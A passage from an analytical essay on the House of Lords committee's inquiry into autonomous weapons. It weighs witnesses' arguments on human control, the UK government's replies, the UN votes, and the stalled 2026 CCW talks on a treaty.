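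The evidence for automation bias is good, but it does not fully justify rejecting Level 3. Cummings's result concerns cases where the computer is wrong, so it does not show whether a person and a computer together do better overall than a person alone. Sharkey accepted Level 2 if the operator had enough time to think, and more time might improve Level 3 as well. He also required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out a lot of ordinary artillery, since a gun crew firing at a map reference often cannot see the target and can never stop a shell once it is fired.

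The levels also fit badly with the missile defences that Sharkey accepted in 2023. *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, describes systems such as Iron Dome as so fast that operators can do little except switch them on and off. To address this problem, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for Sharkey's committee, proposed "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works would determine which level of control the law required. A gun that defends a ship at sea could then operate with less human control than a drone over a town.

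### The committee's recommendations and the government's reply

The committee accepted most of what Sharkey said about testing. It concluded that testing autonomous weapons against every possible scenario was extremely challenging "and indeed may be impossible". But it did not conclude that all such weapons must be unlawful. It said only systems meeting "sufficient" standards of reliability and predictability should enter use. It also asked the government to develop standards for testing them, covering the quality of data and how people and machines interact. It did not say how reliable a system must be, which is the hardest question if complete testing is impossible.

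The peers also drew on Dear and Deverell. They thought AI-enabled weapons might reduce casualties, and they told the government to compare the weapons' performance with that of fallible humans. But in the passage Drone Wars quotes, they considered human control over deployment essential for moral agency as well as legal compliance. A machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would meet only the legal concern.

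The committee therefore wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment, particularly in selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted training that would give operators the confidence to override the machine. It asked ministers to prove to Parliament that Britain had an effective system of Article 36 reviews. Moyes had wanted to ban weapons that keep learning new target profiles after activation, but the committee asked instead for thresholds that would trigger a new review when a weapon changed its behaviour.

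In its reply, the UK Government agreed that people must remain accountable and promised "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". It said that a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon used in a complex city. This is close to what Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed, but they wanted rules stating which level of control each situation required, and the government offered none. Yusef had already complained to the peers that "context-appropriate" did not specify which contexts counted, who decided what was appropriate or how anyone would check.

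The government also interprets involvement very broadly, to include the judgements of people who design and test a system, set its limits and investigate afterwards. A weapon at Sharkey's Level 5 could therefore qualify if people had constrained it carefully enough beforehand. This may be sensible for a ship's gun, but it is a much weaker commitment than requiring somebody to consider each target.

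Ministers said the ministry's testing processes were already "robust and effective" and that they would update standards as necessary. They described Article 36 reviews as a continuing process and accepted that a material change to a weapon would require another review, but they set no thresholds for what counted as material. They promised to make "every effort" to be transparent and pointed to private briefings they had given the committee. Neither the promise nor the briefings do much to answer Lord Browne's complaint that nobody outside the government can judge the reviews.

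The reply also promised new rules on dependable AI, which the ministry published in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936. The rules cover the ministry's use of AI generally, including in weapons. They make senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI and require project teams to assess ethical risks and plan for testing throughout a system's life. They partly meet the standards the committee wanted, but they are mainly procedural and leave the amount of human control over a weapon's targets to depend on the context.

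A human decision may be worth little if the person making it cannot question the information behind it. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If an officer approved a computer's suggestion with no real chance to question it, this was the kind of control Sharkey called unacceptable in 2018. But if old intelligence wrongly listed the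 school as a military site, even an officer with plenty of time might have approved the strike.

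## Whether the UK should lead on a treaty

Lord Clement-Jones asked the panel how far the UK was a leading voice on international regulation. Sharkey replied that it could be one if it stepped up, but that British diplomats "tend to just go with what the United States says". He said he often saw the two delegations huddled in a corner.

Sharkey's more serious complaint was about how ministers had answered parliamentary questions for years. They said that Britain did not need to support a prohibition because it would not develop autonomous weapons. He called this "extremely blinkered", because the point of a ban was to stop less responsible countries. His argument is sound, but only if a ban would restrain those countries. A British promise restrains only Britain, and a state that has already renounced a weapon gives up little by banning it.

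Moyes was gentler. He praised the civil servants who worked on the subject and told the Bishop of Coventry that he was not "a million miles away" from them on human control, though they differed over whether to turn it into international rules. He thought political leadership was missing, even though the government had written a good deal in its own foreign policy review about Britain being at the forefront of setting norms.

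He proposed judging Britain by its response to a resolution he expected at the UN General Assembly that October. The resolution would probably invite the Secretary-General to consult all states, without deciding what the consultation should lead to. Britain could support it and encourage others to join, or try to keep the conversation in Geneva, which he called "a rather stifled pool". In closing, he recommended that Britain join the resolution. Walker agreed, and Sharkey added that Britain should accept a prohibition.

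Moyes also expected an international legal instrument within "three, four or five years", or between mid-2026 and mid-2028. He said it would come sooner if Britain worked on it.

### Whether adversaries would obey

The main objection to a treaty is that Britain would keep to it and its enemies would not. Lord Hamilton's question about North Korean sentry guns came closest to raising this, and Moyes was consistent in his answer. But nobody asked the harder question of whether South Korea should give up such guns if the North kept its own.

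The UK Government made the objection in full in its February 2024 reply to the committee. It said that Britain and its partners opposed autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, whereas potential adversaries had made no similar commitment. It predicted that those adversaries would use "international pressure and legal instruments" to hold back legitimate research while pursuing irresponsible uses themselves. It concluded that Britain had to keep its "freedom of action" to develop lawful defences. Sharkey had accused ministers of forgetting that other countries existed, but here they considered other countries and reached the opposite conclusion from his.

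Their argument assumes that a treaty would take away something Britain wants. If a treaty banned only weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, Britain would be giving up weapons it already says it opposes, and Russia would have no greater advantage if it cheated than if it had never signed. Britain would lose out only if the ban were broader than its own policy, or if it later wanted to change that policy. The first worry is reasonable because these weapons are so hard to define, but the second is difficult to reconcile with the government's promises.

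The prediction about legal instruments does not fit Russia well. Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) lists Russia, India, Belarus and Mali as the four countries that voted against the resolution. A state that hoped to restrict Britain with a treaty would probably not work so hard to prevent one. China fits the prediction better. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using such weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that the ban might not cover anything it is building.

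Sharkey and Moyes assume that a ban can change the behaviour of states that never wanted it. Moyes cited the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the open trade in these mines almost stopped, which suggests that the stigma also affected states outside the treaty. Since 2022, however, Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all British allies, acted on the same objection that ministers raised and decided to leave the treaty, because they did not want to face Russia without mines.

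The ban on blinding lasers is more encouraging. States agreed it in 1995, before any army depended on the weapon, and it has largely held. This supports Moyes's view that it is easier to set a limit early. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, and they have much more use for cheap drones that keep flying when the enemy jams their radio link. Compliance would also be harder to check than under the ban on mines, since the same drone might fly with or without an operator depending on its software.

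### What the committee asked for

In paragraph 204 of its report, the committee called for "a swift agreement of an effective international instrument on lethal AWS". It thought states needed to reach a consensus on the criteria a system must meet to comply with IHL, and it considered retaining human moral agency central to this. It said non-compliant systems "should be prohibited" and the government "should be a leader in this effort".

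This gave Sharkey the leadership he wanted, but it did not clearly give him the ban. Diplomats use "instrument" for almost any agreed text, including binding treaties and non-binding declarations, and the committee did not say which it meant.

The committee also proposed to prohibit weapons that could not comply with the law, whereas Sharkey wanted to prohibit a type of weapon. Armies are already forbidden to use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the committee's prohibition would add something only if states agreed on detailed criteria, such as how predictable a weapon must be or how long it may search for targets. Until then, a manufacturer could argue that its product complied. The prohibition would not cover Moyes's proposed ban on systems that target people, because he defended that ban as a precaution that went beyond existing law.

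In principle, the formula could still have led to something like Sharkey's ban. He believed nobody could guarantee that any autonomous weapon would obey the law, so hardly any would pass if the criteria required such a guarantee. But the committee asked ministers to show that British systems would have "sufficient levels of human control" to comply with IHL, which implies it thought some could pass.

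The committee was much more direct about nuclear weapons. In paragraph 161, it told the government to lead in seeking a worldwide ban on using AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. It cited the risks in current AI systems and the danger of escalation. None of the three witnesses on 8 June had asked for this ban. Because the recommendation names the use of AI to be banned, it doesn't require a definition of an autonomous weapon or a judgement about IHL.

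It is also very broad. Taken literally, it would cover software that sorts data from early-warning radars or keeps a communications network running, as well as any program that could order a launch. Ministers did not accept it. They repeated a promise to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said they were encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on a similar principle in November 2024. Such promises keep a person in charge of the launch decision but allow AI to produce the warning this person acts on, perhaps with only minutes to question it.

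### The government's reply and the Lords debate

On a treaty for autonomous weapons, ministers told the committee that IHL was already an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". They considered the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva the most appropriate place to advance negotiations.

They also claimed that Britain was already playing a leading role there. In March 2023 it had co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that "by their nature" could not be used lawfully. In May it had joined 51 other states in a statement acknowledging that the law already prohibited some weapons. It had also proposed that the group write an authoritative account of how IHL applies to these systems, with agreed good practice.

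This record shows more activity than Sharkey allowed for, but it does not really refute him, because the United States was the leading sponsor of the draft articles and the other sponsors were its allies. The list also shows how close the committee's formula was to existing British policy, since both would prohibit systems that could not comply with the law. The committee and the government disagreed about whether this required anything new, and the committee's call for "swift agreement" of an instrument implies that it did.

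In the Lords debate of 19 April 2024, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, kept to the government's position on a treaty. The Labour government elected that July praised the experts' draft text in 2025, but it appears to have kept its predecessor's preference for talks in Geneva and has not taken up Sharkey's call for a prohibition.

### The votes in New York

Moyes was almost exactly right about the resolution. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023).

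Britain voted for the resolution, so it met the easier part of Moyes's test. It hardly met the part about leadership, since Austria had led the work on the resolution and Britain was one of a very large majority. The vote also did not show any independence from Washington, because the United States voted in favour too.

States passed a second resolution in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It set up informal consultations in New York during 2025 but did not start treaty negotiations, because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) explains. Governments could therefore vote for these resolutions without committing to a treaty, which helps to explain the large majorities.

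Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the First Committee called on the experts in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and this time the United States voted against. Britain appears to have stayed with the majority. If so, this counts against Sharkey's claim that Britain simply follows the Americans, at least when they oppose a resolution outright. Support recovered to 163 states in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

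### The talks in Geneva

In November 2023 CCW members, including Britain, told Britain's preferred group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the work and produced successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

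In early September 2026 the group agreed its text, including a description of lethal autonomous weapons that is now the nearest thing to an international definition. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November, was to decide whether to take the next step.

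Seven states had proposed negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW): Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of meetings in 2027, after which negotiators would submit a draft protocol, the CCW's term for a binding set of rules on one kind of weapon. The proposal did not specify any prohibitions, so a government could have sponsored it without first agreeing what to ban. Britain did not sponsor it, although this was probably its clearest chance to lead since the hearing.

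About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so majority support was not enough to adopt them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him.

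Russia delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. During the week, the proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

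States therefore agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without promising to make it binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short. The Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations under way by the end of 2026.

The Lords committee had used the same vague word, "instrument", three years earlier. In Geneva the vagueness helped opponents of a treaty, who could accept an instrument as long as its legal status stayed open. The outcome also lacks a prohibition on non-compliant systems, the one thing the committee was clear about.

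Moyes's forecast now looks too optimistic. The experts may finish a text by 2028, but any one state can still stop it from becoming law. British leadership probably would not have changed this in November, since Russia was willing to hold out against about 100 countries.

Walker had warned the peers that Russia was deciding the ambition, scope and pace of the CCW's work, and suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The argument for staying in Geneva is that the major military powers are all there, and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries unlikely to misuse the weapons. But their presence is much less useful if they can prevent a treaty.

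Britain faced this choice over anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Governments negotiated bans on both outside the CCW after it failed to deliver them, and Britain joined both treaties. During the final talks on cluster munitions in 2008, Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give up weapons that the British military wanted to keep, which helped conclude the negotiations. That is fairly good evidence for Moyes's claim that a treaty comes sooner when Britain works for it. Russia and the United States stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty as well, and Russia has since used the weapons extensively in Ukraine.
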